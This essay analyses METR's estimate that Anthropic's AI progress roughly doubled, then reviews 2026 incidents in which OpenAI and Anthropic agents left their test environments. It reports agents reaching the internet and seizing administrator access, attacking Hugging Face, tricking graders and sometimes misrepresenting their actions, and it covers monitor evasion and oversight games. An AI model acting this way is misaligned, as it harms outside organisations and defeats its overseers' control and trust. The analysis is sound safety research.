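Until November 2026, the public evidence consisted of little more than models, surveys and AI companies' own statements. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the first detailed outside study of how fast one of these companies is progressing.

METR worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about fifteen interviews, and Anthropic gave it benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on headcount, spending on AI agents, the efficiency of its training methods and the computing power it used to train its models. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI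 Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to the company's internal systems or unreleased models. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmark results into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year the company made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two.

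This result depends heavily on unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies three recent ones, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training finished between July and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's is higher because it includes the newer systems. The unreleased models make it very hard to argue that there was a single jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, with no change in the underlying rate. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could still argue this.

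| What METR measured or judged | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be a surprise |

METR's overall judgement spans a wider range than the confidence interval because the interval covers only statistical error in one index. The judgement compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, and it applies to well-specified tasks with easily checked results. METR says the judgement might be too high because AECI concentrates on verifiable tasks, Anthropic's growth in its early years may have been unusually slow, and factors unrelated to AI may have contributed more than METR allowed for. It might also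 be too low, because some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and AECI has sometimes understated growth in models' real-world capabilities.

The figure of 1.4 deserves more attention. METR suggests two reasons why the acceleration looks smaller when other companies' models are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. If the first is right, part of the doubling is an artefact of a low starting point.

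An index also has no natural unit, so ten points at the top of the scale may not represent the same amount of progress as ten points lower down. When Epoch AI examined whether AI capabilities in general had accelerated, three of its four measures showed that they had. The fourth, based on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, showed no acceleration.

Still, METR's staff had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and AI progress depends heavily on growing computing power. Most of those who worked on the project came to believe in the doubling after seeing the internal data, though some on the team still disagree or have considerable doubts. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, the control researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The sceptics' change of mind counts in favour of the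 finding, although readers can't see most of the evidence that persuaded them.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present acceleration. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the earlier pace without AI's help. METR stresses that the share is very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

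Methods devised by people have sped up AI progress before, without any need for AI to do the research. Epoch AI found that the acceleration in its three measures best fits the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Their scores have risen two to three times as fast as those of other models. Several changes came together in those months, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and more computing power spent on each answer.

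Anthropic staff report much larger productivity gains from AI than benchmarks suggest. In informal Slack polls, those who used the most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the figure they had given a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. METR treats this as very weak evidence. Respondents put little effort into their answers, and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A researcher who finishes the code in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the experiment.

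In a survey that METR published in May, estimates of how much AI helps depended heavily on the wording of the question. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI tools, but put the increase in the value of their work at only 1.4 to 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, probably because they knew of earlier research in which people had overestimated how much AI helped them.

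Output is a little harder to misjudge. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to this figure, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and no wordier. In every model, coding agents alone had more than doubled what a researcher could achieve. Others at METR disagree, and it is a large assumption that the code was no wordier. Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic's overall progress may not have doubled.

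Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes the most specific criticism of METR's 80% figure. If AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, and the company has a strong incentive to buy more chips to test them. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but that doesn't cover the chips used for experiments. Once Tadepalli accounts for those chips, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

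Tadepalli uses an equation from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45. To double progress through labour alone, AI would have to make labour about 3.5 times as productive, since 2^(1/0.55) ≈ 3.5. If computing power for research grew in step with labour, doubling both would be enough, and labour would account for 55% of the gain. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is in line with Tadepalli's conclusion, though he says the conclusion doesn't depend on this equation. The exponent for computing power may be too high, because it implies that a tenfold cut in chips would slow research by 65%, whereas the researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* expected 40%.

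If Anthropic bought the extra chips because AI had made them worth buying, then AI arguably caused that part of the acceleration too, though less directly. That is a reasonable way to explain the past year, but Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for predicting a software explosion, because a loop that needs ever more chips for experiments can go no faster than the company can obtain them. A regulator could also slow such a loop by limiting the company's chips. Tadepalli argues that his result favours limits on research computing power, the kind of cap discussed above as an alternative to a waiting period.

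### Whether the speed-up will compound

One would expect a doubled pace early in a software explosion, but also without any feedback. If AI did half of all research instantly and left the other half unchanged, progress would become twice as fast and then stay at that pace. As AI takes over more tasks, the pace can keep rising for a long time even with r well below 1, which from outside would look much like compounding. This fits Dean Ball's reading of the study as good evidence of weak recursion and almost none of strong recursion, though Ball is concerned with who directs the research, not with the value of r.

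METR looked for obstacles that might stop progress in the next twelve months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, data, training compute or computing power for experiments, and concluded that there is a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it is not confident in its final view. An absence of bottlenecks also would not show that r is above 1, because research could still get steadily harder without any bottleneck stopping it.

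This is also where the redactions do the most damage. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including, as Mowshowitz notes, the analysis of the bottlenecks. METR could still state its broad conclusions and say which depended on hidden material, but it concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important. Some of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. An outsider therefore can't tell whether "no significant bottlenecks" reflects strong data or a divided team's best guess.

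Mowshowitz reads the results more boldly and thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's index of its own research and projected that Claude would lead the research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. The index has risen quickly, but it has covered less than a year, Anthropic rates itself, and the tasks that AI took over first were presumably the easiest to hand over. METR heard from staff that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger role. According to ETV Bharat, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic understands METR to have concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, and that the pace could by default accelerate further.

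Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has very likely sped up, probably by a factor of about two. AI likely caused a large part of this speed-up, with estimates ranging from a little under half to about 80%. Whether the speed-up will compound is an open question, and plausible values of r still fall on both sides of 1. All of these measurements come from one company over a single year.

A clear test of compounding would need a company where AI already did nearly all the research, leaving little room for more automation, and where the supply of chips had stopped growing. If progress still kept speeding up, r would have to be above 1. No company is in that position yet, and one that reached it could find out only by letting AI keep improving AI under whatever controls it had at the time.

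## How quickly labs have learned from failures

If the pace of AI progress doubles, the effect on control depends on how long companies take to find and repair a broken safeguard. Outsiders had very little evidence about this until July 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Both companies later published accounts of what they had missed and changed.

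The most serious case was the attack on Hugging Face, which helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could exploit software flaws, and had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full ability. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it, often because their own task was impossible.

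| Incident | Occurred | Detected | Disclosed | Controls changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents take control of an internal software service | June 26 to July 4 | June 27 and July 5, by OpenAI | To the supplier July 6; full public account August 26 | July 5–6 |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By July 16, by Hugging Face; OpenAI traced it to its own agents July 20 | July 16 by Hugging Face; July 21 by OpenAI | From July 20; largest training run restarted August 28 |
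| Claude models enter real systems during misconfigured evaluations (three incidents) | From April | In a review Anthropic began July 23 | July 30 | By August 31 |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK government test | Unknown | By the UK AI Security Institute; date unknown | August 4 | By August 31 |
| OpenAI agents use a German wiki site as a message board | Earlier in 2026; exact date unknown | Unknown | Unknown; press report September 7 | Unknown |
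| OpenAI research model gains limited internet access | September 20 | By OpenAI; date unknown | By September 25 | Training resumed October 1 |

Outsiders were often the first to notice. Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI worked out whose agents were responsible. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported the case involving Mythos 5. Anthropic found its own three incidents only because OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its evaluation records. A letter from Rep. Casar's office points out that the earliest went undetected for about three months, and that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught any of the three.

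Some gaps lasted much longer. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. Those filters guard against people misusing a model, so this failure differs from agents breaking out of a test. But it shows that a safeguard can be missing for most of a year at a company that takes safeguards seriously.

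### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident traces the trouble to the spring. On May 12, during training, an agent that couldn't find a file it needed left a note asking for it on an internal service that supplies agents with software packages. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By May 26, agents had also used the service to reach the internet, which was forbidden. Around then, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and some of the internet access.

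On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation and saw that its agents were exchanging messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. Responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of the service only on July 5, after the agents' heavy use had crashed it. Even then, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

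OpenAI repaired the service quickly. It took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the flaws it knew about and had a rebuilt version running early on July 6. Evaluations resumed on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents reached the public internet again. They had a new message board later that day, and three days later they were inside Hugging Face's systems.

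OpenAI had closed particular routes but had not removed agents' reasons for looking for them. One reason was that the test included 198 tasks, out of 898 (22%), that no OpenAI model had ever solved across many attempts. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

Another reason was that part of the main model's training took place during the weeks when the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI later found in its records that the model had sometimes been rewarded for probing systems it was not supposed to touch, and that it did this more often as training went on. So while a control stays broken, the next model may learn to exploit the gap. This is a documented form of the contamination that critics of incremental tightening worry about, and it happened without scheming.

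The model also wasn't a huge advance over its predecessors. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the test. It differed mainly in being more persistent.

Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On July 19 OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside its research systems, and responders began stopping the evaluation five and a half hours later. On July 20 they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which made it likely that both companies were investigating the same incident.

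### What the companies changed

OpenAI cut off its research agents' network access on July 20 and restored it case by case. By July 23, staff had reported shutting down all work with the family of models responsible. But on July 29 they found another version still in use and shut that down too, so switching off every version they knew of took nine days.

OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. *Path to Astra* (2026), also from OpenAI, reports that this run restarted on August 28, once new security requirements were in place, while some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

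The change most relevant to response time was in monitoring. OpenAI had focused on internal use of its frontier models and on its main training runs, and had not monitored all the work in which models used tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. The monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as running the models it monitors.

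OpenAI claims in its technical report that this system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, the company has fixed the weakness that led to the most damage. But OpenAI already understood the attack when it made this judgement, and Wijk and colleagues did not investigate the company's fixes.

Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. An outside organisation had mistakenly left a test environment open to the internet, and Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence and had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation records afterwards. It paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and halted its riskier training environments for several weeks.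 Before resuming the tests, it built a monitor that can block an attempted escape, and asked outside testers to check that each environment was sealed and each task solvable.

The same post describes an earlier problem that bears more directly on whether controls can keep up. A training environment is a simulated task on which a model practises, and a badly designed one can teach the model to cheat. By the spring, Anthropic was producing these environments faster than its systems could vet them. To catch up, in April it stopped all changes to them for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use as faulty. It still suspects that faults it missed contributed to the summer's incidents.

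KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* reports that OpenAI had to pause training in September for the second time in three months, and links the pause to agents that had probed government websites. The Indian Express' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* links it to a research model that had gained limited internet access through a configuration error. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training on October 1.

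### Whether a repair arrives in time

We can use these dates to put rough numbers into the earlier test. Under that test, present controls last through one repair only if the acceleration factor a times the response lag L is less than the safety margin M.

The attack on Hugging Face ended on July 13 and OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28, a lag of 46 days. The best available figure for a is METR's estimate of 1.9, though it comes from a study of a different company, Anthropic. Multiplying the lag by a shows that the remaining controls would have to cope with about 87 days' worth of progress at the earlier pace during the repair.

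The 46 days are only a rough stand-in for the lag. They may be too many, since OpenAI had some new controls in force within a week, and it says that its concerns about Astra contributed to the delay. They may also be too few, because the first control had failed by May. The result depends heavily on which dates one chooses:

| Period | Days | Days of progress if a = 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| End of the Hugging Face attack to OpenAI's first containment measures | 7 | 13 |
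| OpenAI's September incident to the resumption of training | 11 | 21 |
| End of the Hugging Face attack to the restart of the largest run | 46 | 87 |
| Anthropic's first incident to the start of its review | At least 84 | At least 160 |
| OpenAI's first sighting of the agents' messages to the restart | About 94 | About 179 |

The two longest periods both include months in which nobody had noticed the failure or understood how serious it was. In these cases, faster detection would have saved more time than faster repair. Even if Anthropic could have repaired its safeguard overnight, it would still have lost nearly all of the 84 days.

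Pausing also changes the calculation, because the test assumes that a company keeps developing and using its systems while it repairs the controls. OpenAI stopped using the models responsible and held back its largest run. It gave up research by doing so, but it didn't need its old controls to withstand the full 87 days.

AI should make repairs faster too, and the test can take account of that. Suppose that 10 of the 46 days can't be hurried and that AI can speed up the other 36. This split is invented, but it shows what happens when AI accelerates both research and repair:

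| Speed of research (a) | Speed of the flexible part of the repair | Lag | Days of progress during the repair | If repairs stay at their present speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | As now | 46 days | 87 | 87 |
| 10 | 10 times faster | 13.6 days | 136 | 460 |
| 30 | 30 times faster | 11.2 days | 336 | 1,380 |

At ten times the earlier pace, the lag is 10 + 36/10 = 13.6 days, which allows 10 × 13.6 = 136 days' worth of progress at the earlier pace. At thirty times, the lag is 10 + 36/30 = 11.2 days, which allows 30 × 11.2 = 336 days' worth. Faster repair means much less progress during each repair than in the last column, but the amount still rises as the pace increases.

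The fixed part causes the increase. When research and repair speed up by the same factor, research always makes 36 days of progress during the flexible part, because the two effects cancel. During the 10 fixed days, it makes 100 days of progress at ten times the pace and 300 at thirty times. The fixed part accounts for the larger share once the factor passes 3.6. With the nine-month safety margin from the earlier example, the controls would last through a repair at ten times the pace but not at thirty, and the limit would be about 24 times.

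Nobody knows how long the fixed part is. It would include the time people need to agree on what happened, wait for outside organisations to respond, and see whether a new safeguard works in normal use. The Decoder reports that METR thinks a full investigation into an incident's root causes could take weeks or months. If 30 of the 46 days were fixed, the response in the tenfold case would span 316 days of progress instead of 136.

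Companies can shorten the fixed part by automating some decisions. OpenAI is working on a way to end an evaluation automatically if alerted staff don't respond quickly. That seems sensible for stopping a system, since a false alarm only wastes some work. Letting a machine decide when the system is safe to restart would be much riskier.

### Whether AI speeds up safety work as much

The table assumes that AI speeds up repairs as much as it speeds up research. If research ran ten times faster but the flexible part of the repair ran only five times faster, the lag would be 17.2 days, during which research would make 172 days of progress at its original speed. How much AI helps safety work therefore matters almost as much as how much it helps research in general.

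Anthropic has tested this by having Claude develop methods for correcting alignment failures in AI models. It rejected a method if it damaged any of a limited set of other abilities chosen in advance. Anthropic calls the findings encouraging, but the failures in the study were narrower than those of the models it sells. It also did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training on other tasks, or whether the accepted methods had damaged abilities outside the chosen set.

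Another limitation it mentions is that some failures are too rare or too recent to have a benchmark. Automated researchers need something to measure, and in early July OpenAI had no test for the kind of behaviour that led to the attack on Hugging Face, though it built one afterwards. AI may therefore help a great deal once people have recognised a failure and written a test for it, but in this summer's incidents recognising the failure took the longest.

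AI already helps with the investigations. Wijk and colleagues had more than a thousand very long transcripts to study and six days at OpenAI's offices, spread over two and a half weeks. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, using about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. People could hardly have read all the transcripts in that time, but the investigators describe the agents as "often-unreliable".

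A fast check can also be wasted if a person misjudges its result. At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use. In its assessment of the July incidents, Anthropic says that improving monitoring and reducing reward hacking (earning rewards by cheating) get harder as models advance.

Companies could make up for this by giving safety research more computing power. While its share is small, they can increase it greatly without slowing other work by much. Doubling the 6% share that safety work received in Anthropic's July sample would cut the computing power for everything else from 94% to 88% of the total. If each kind of research depends on computing power as in Greenblatt's equation, with an exponent of 0.45 and no change in labour, safety research would go about 37% faster and the rest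 about 3% slower. Nobody has shown that safety research follows this equation.

It is harder to tell whether safety is keeping pace. Chan and colleagues complained that existing data may not show whether automation helps capability or safety more. That complaint still applies, because companies publish many measures of capability and few comparable measures of safety.

A lower failure rate doesn't show whether risk has fallen without an estimate of the damage each failure could do. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the failure rate fell almost fivefold, from 41% to 8.5%. But Astra was also the first model that OpenAI placed at its critical level of cyber capability. If a new model could do ten times as much damage each time its safeguards failed, the expected damage would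 be about twice as high despite a fivefold fall in the failure rate.

Response time may be a better basis for comparison, since a × L already measures safety work against the pace of capabilities. Companies could report it for every serious incident, along with how long the failure went unnoticed and who found it. If a × L kept falling while progress sped up, that would be good evidence for incremental tightening. OpenAI's fell from about 87 days of progress in the summer to about 21 in September, but the September incident was much smaller, so it would probably have been quicker to fix anyway.

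### Whether the lessons carried over

Fixing individual flaws did not protect OpenAI for long. Its repair of July 5–6 held for two days. On July 19, agents running on a different internal model found material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. In September the weak point was a configuration error. A company that fixes flaws one at a time is at a disadvantage against thousands of agents looking for the next one, especially since staff keep introducing new flaws as they change the systems.

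Lessons about causes seem more likely to last. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. OpenAI also found that its own model had been rewarded for cheating during training. Removing opportunities to cheat could therefore prevent kinds of failure that neither company has seen, although Anthropic stresses that cheating is not the only cause.

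Some evidence suggests that OpenAI has also changed how its models behave. OpenAI took the hardest tasks from the evaluation behind the Hugging Face attack and added tempting targets that a model could attack instead of solving the task. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. The difference is impressive, but OpenAI designed the test around a failure it already knew about, so the result is weaker evidence of how Astra would behave in an unfamiliar situation.

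Anthropic had a similar problem before July. It says its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour it saw, including one with a faulty environment and no permitted solution. These tests will probably catch the same failure if it happens again, but would be less useful against one that looked quite different.

Companies also learned from each other, but only after disclosure, as Anthropic did in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI kept quiet for weeks about an earlier incident that closely resembled the one at Hugging Face. Other developers might have started looking for similar incidents sooner if they had known. The industry's response lag therefore includes the time a company keeps a failure to itself.

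A list of known incidents also doesn't give the true rate of failure. Since July, OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI found this activity through a broad review of past records, so the number of known incidents may have risen suddenly only because people had begun to look.

The agents in the Hugging Face attack were also unusually easy to study, whereas the silent-failure argument concerns systems that would hide their plans better. OpenAI found that the agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders, and saw little evidence that they had tried to mislead human reviewers. But Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated misrepresented some of the agents' actions, always on a small scale. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed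 affected the records its graders and monitors rely on.

Incidents give a rough measure of L but reveal little about M, since a safeguard that hasn't failed yet might have years of margin left or almost none. Companies therefore have to look for weaknesses before an agent finds them. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI control, found several in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but The Indian Express reports that METR and Redwood have not verified the fixes.

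## At what level of capability control would fail

A company that knew its exact pace of progress and response lag would still need to know its safety margin to tell whether its repairs would arrive in time. That margin depends on how capable a system must be to defeat the company's present controls. There is no single threshold, because the outcome also depends on how good the overseers are, what access the system has and how much harm it could do.

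An agent that edits code in a closed environment, with a person reading every change, may be easy to control. The same agent might be impossible to control if it had administrator rights over the company's research computers and only a much weaker model checked its records.

The miss rate an overseer can tolerate depends on how many actions the harm takes and whether it can be undone. Suppose a monitor catches half of all harmful actions, each independently of the others. If the harm takes ten actions, the agent gets through all ten unnoticed about once in a thousand attempts (0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001). If one action is enough and nobody can undo it, the agent succeeds half the time. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) assesses reversible and irreversible threats separately, presumably for this reason.

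### Inability, control and trust

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sorted the arguments that AI developers could use into four kinds, which they expect developers to rely on roughly in this order as systems become more powerful:

| Argument | What the developer claims | What it depends on |
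|---|---|---|
| Inability | The system couldn't cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even unmonitored and with a lot of computing power | Tests that bring out everything the system can do |
| Control | The system can't cause a catastrophe given the controls around it | Testers who are about as good as the system at finding ways past the controls |
| Trustworthiness | The system may be able to cause a catastrophe, but reliably behaves as intended | Good behaviour in tests carrying over to real use |
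| Deference | Credible AI advisers judge the system safe | Advisers who are trustworthy and at least as reliable as human judges |

To argue that a system is unable to cause a catastrophe, a red team (testers who play the attacker) first works out how an unrestricted system could cause one. It then designs tasks that any system with that ability should be able to do. If the system fails them even after being trained on them, the developer can claim that it isn't dangerous. This argument no longer works for a model once it passes the tasks, or once the tests stop being informative, as Anthropic's best tests of research ability have.

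The developer must then show that its controls would hold even if the system tried its best to get past them. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) points out that such a test is valid only while the red team's best strategies are at least as good as the system's own. That assumption becomes difficult to justify once the system's abilities are comparable to those of human experts. The controls may therefore keep working for some time after the developer can no longer show that they do.

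Beyond that level, the developer has to rely on alignment instead of control, trusting that the system's aims are good. Clymer and colleagues thought that the main arguments for trusting an advanced system would probably need fundamental research advances. They also rated sixteen examples of safety arguments for practicality, strength and how well each would apply to very powerful systems, and none got full marks on all three. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that only inability arguments had relatively well-established methods, and that developers would come to depend on the others when the stakes were higher.

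A model can be in several of these categories at once. It might be unable to design a new weapon, able to steal its own weights unless restrained, and trusted not to slightly underperform on safety research, where poor effort is hard to detect. If a model improved at everything, control would probably fail for some harms before others.

### What happens as the gap widens

Researchers have measured how oversight weakens as a system becomes more capable than its overseer, though only in games. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play as a "Guard" or a "Houdini", with the Guard trying to detect or stop what the Houdini was doing. They played each Guard against each Houdini and converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. If the Houdini's rating is D points above the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(D/400)).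 That is 50% when the two are level, 24% at a gap of 200 points, 9% at 400 and 1% at 800.

The players' ratings in a game differ from their general ability, which Engels and colleagues took from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. They expected general ability to make no difference until a model can play at all, then to raise its rating steadily, and finally to stop mattering once it plays as well as anyone can. A simple counting game followed this pattern fairly closely. They then fitted lines to four games that resemble real oversight and estimated how often the overseer would win against a system 400 points ahead in general ability:

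| Game | What the overseer has to do | Chance of success | Who gains more from general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify the player who is secretly eliminating them | 13.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | 51.7% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a flaw that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% | Attacker |
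| Wargames | A monitor stops a fictional company's AI from escaping | 9.4% | Overseer |

These estimates already assume the best use of intermediate models between the overseer and its target. At this gap, the overseer's success rate in Debate is much higher than in the rest, but little better than the 50% a judge would get by guessing. In the rest, the overseer usually loses. All the rates fall further against stronger systems.

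The figures are also far from what a safety case would need. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe during a period of use. To lose only one game in a thousand, an overseer would need a lead of about 1,200 points in the game, but the problem is that it is behind. Losing one game is much less serious than a catastrophe, because a company can have several layers of protection.

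Whether attackers or reviewers gain more from general ability may matter more than the percentages. In Backdoor Code, improvement helped the attacker more than the reviewer, which is worrying for companies whose AI systems write most of their code. But the stronger models won more often because their altered programs were more likely to work, not because they hid their flaws better, so their advantage might stop growing once every model could write working programs.

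### Why the games may mislead

The models in these games had been told to deceive. A system that had learned to deceive over a long period of training might be much better at it. The hidden flaws were often obvious to people because the flaws only had to get past automated tests and another model. Outside these games, a flaw could be spread across many files. Debate assumes that the two debaters really oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

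Wargames is the least realistic. Each side lists its actions, and a third model determines what happens over five simulated months. That model repeatedly invented the same scientist, Dr Anya Sharma, for the AI to manipulate, and she appears in 12% of the transcripts. Engels and colleagues warn that role-playing an escape is very different from carrying one out. The result may reflect what the third model treats as plausible in a story as much as what a monitor could prevent.

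Real overseers have advantages that the games leave out. A company can restrict a system's access, run several monitors, and shut the system down on suspicion alone. But a deployed system gets far more attempts than a player in one game.

The 9.4% figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance of containing a real system. The more useful finding is that the effect of a capability gap depends heavily on the task, so a company can choose arrangements in which the overseer has the easier job. The games also involved models from 2025 or earlier, such as GPT-4o, and nobody knows whether the fitted lines hold for today's systems.

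### Whether AI overseers can keep up

If AI systems also do the overseeing, the overseers improve too, and the gap between them and the systems they oversee might stay the same. A company could use a model it trusts to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so they multiply the steps' chances of success to get the chance that the whole chain works.

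Their equations show when the extra steps help. Suppose the final system is 800 points ahead of the first trusted overseer, and that general ability improves both roles equally, point for point. The result then depends on the overseer's built-in advantage, which is how far its rating would exceed the attacker's if both had the same general ability:

| Overseer's built-in advantage | One step | Two steps | Four steps |
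|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 400 points | 9% | 25% | 33% |
| 800 points | 50% | 83% | 88% |

With four steps, each overseer faces a system only 200 points ahead. If the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage, it leads by 200 and has a 76% chance of succeeding at each step, so the chance that all four steps succeed is 0.76⁴, or about 33%. Without any advantage, the overseer has a 24% chance at each step, and the chain almost certainly breaks. Smaller steps therefore help a good deal when the task favours the overseer and make things worse when it doesn't.

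Keeping the gap in general ability constant may also not be enough. Suppose that for every point of general ability, the attacker gained 1.2 points in the game and the overseer gained one. If both progressed by 1,000 points, the balance would shift 200 points towards the attacker, and an overseer who used to win half the time would win 24% of the time. These rates are invented, but the attacker did gain more per point of general ability in Backdoor Code, while the overseer gained more in the other three games.

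A more immediate problem is that a company usually can't yet trust its most capable overseer. If staff need three months to become confident that a new model is a reliable monitor, their most capable trusted monitor will always be about three months behind the newest system. When progress is twice as fast as before, that lag equals six months of improvement at the earlier pace, and when it is ten times as fast, the lag equals thirty. The capability gap stays constant in an explosion only if checking speeds up as much as research does. AI can do some of the checking, but staff would then be relying on the systems whose reliability they were trying to establish.

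Companies already need AI overseers just to get through the volume of work. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed some in which a model had internet access. While gathering material for METR in August, Anthropic found a fourth incident among them, from January, that had gone unnoticed for at least six months.

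Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. People could never have read so many transcripts, but the result is reliable only if the scan picked out the relevant ones and Claude judged them correctly.

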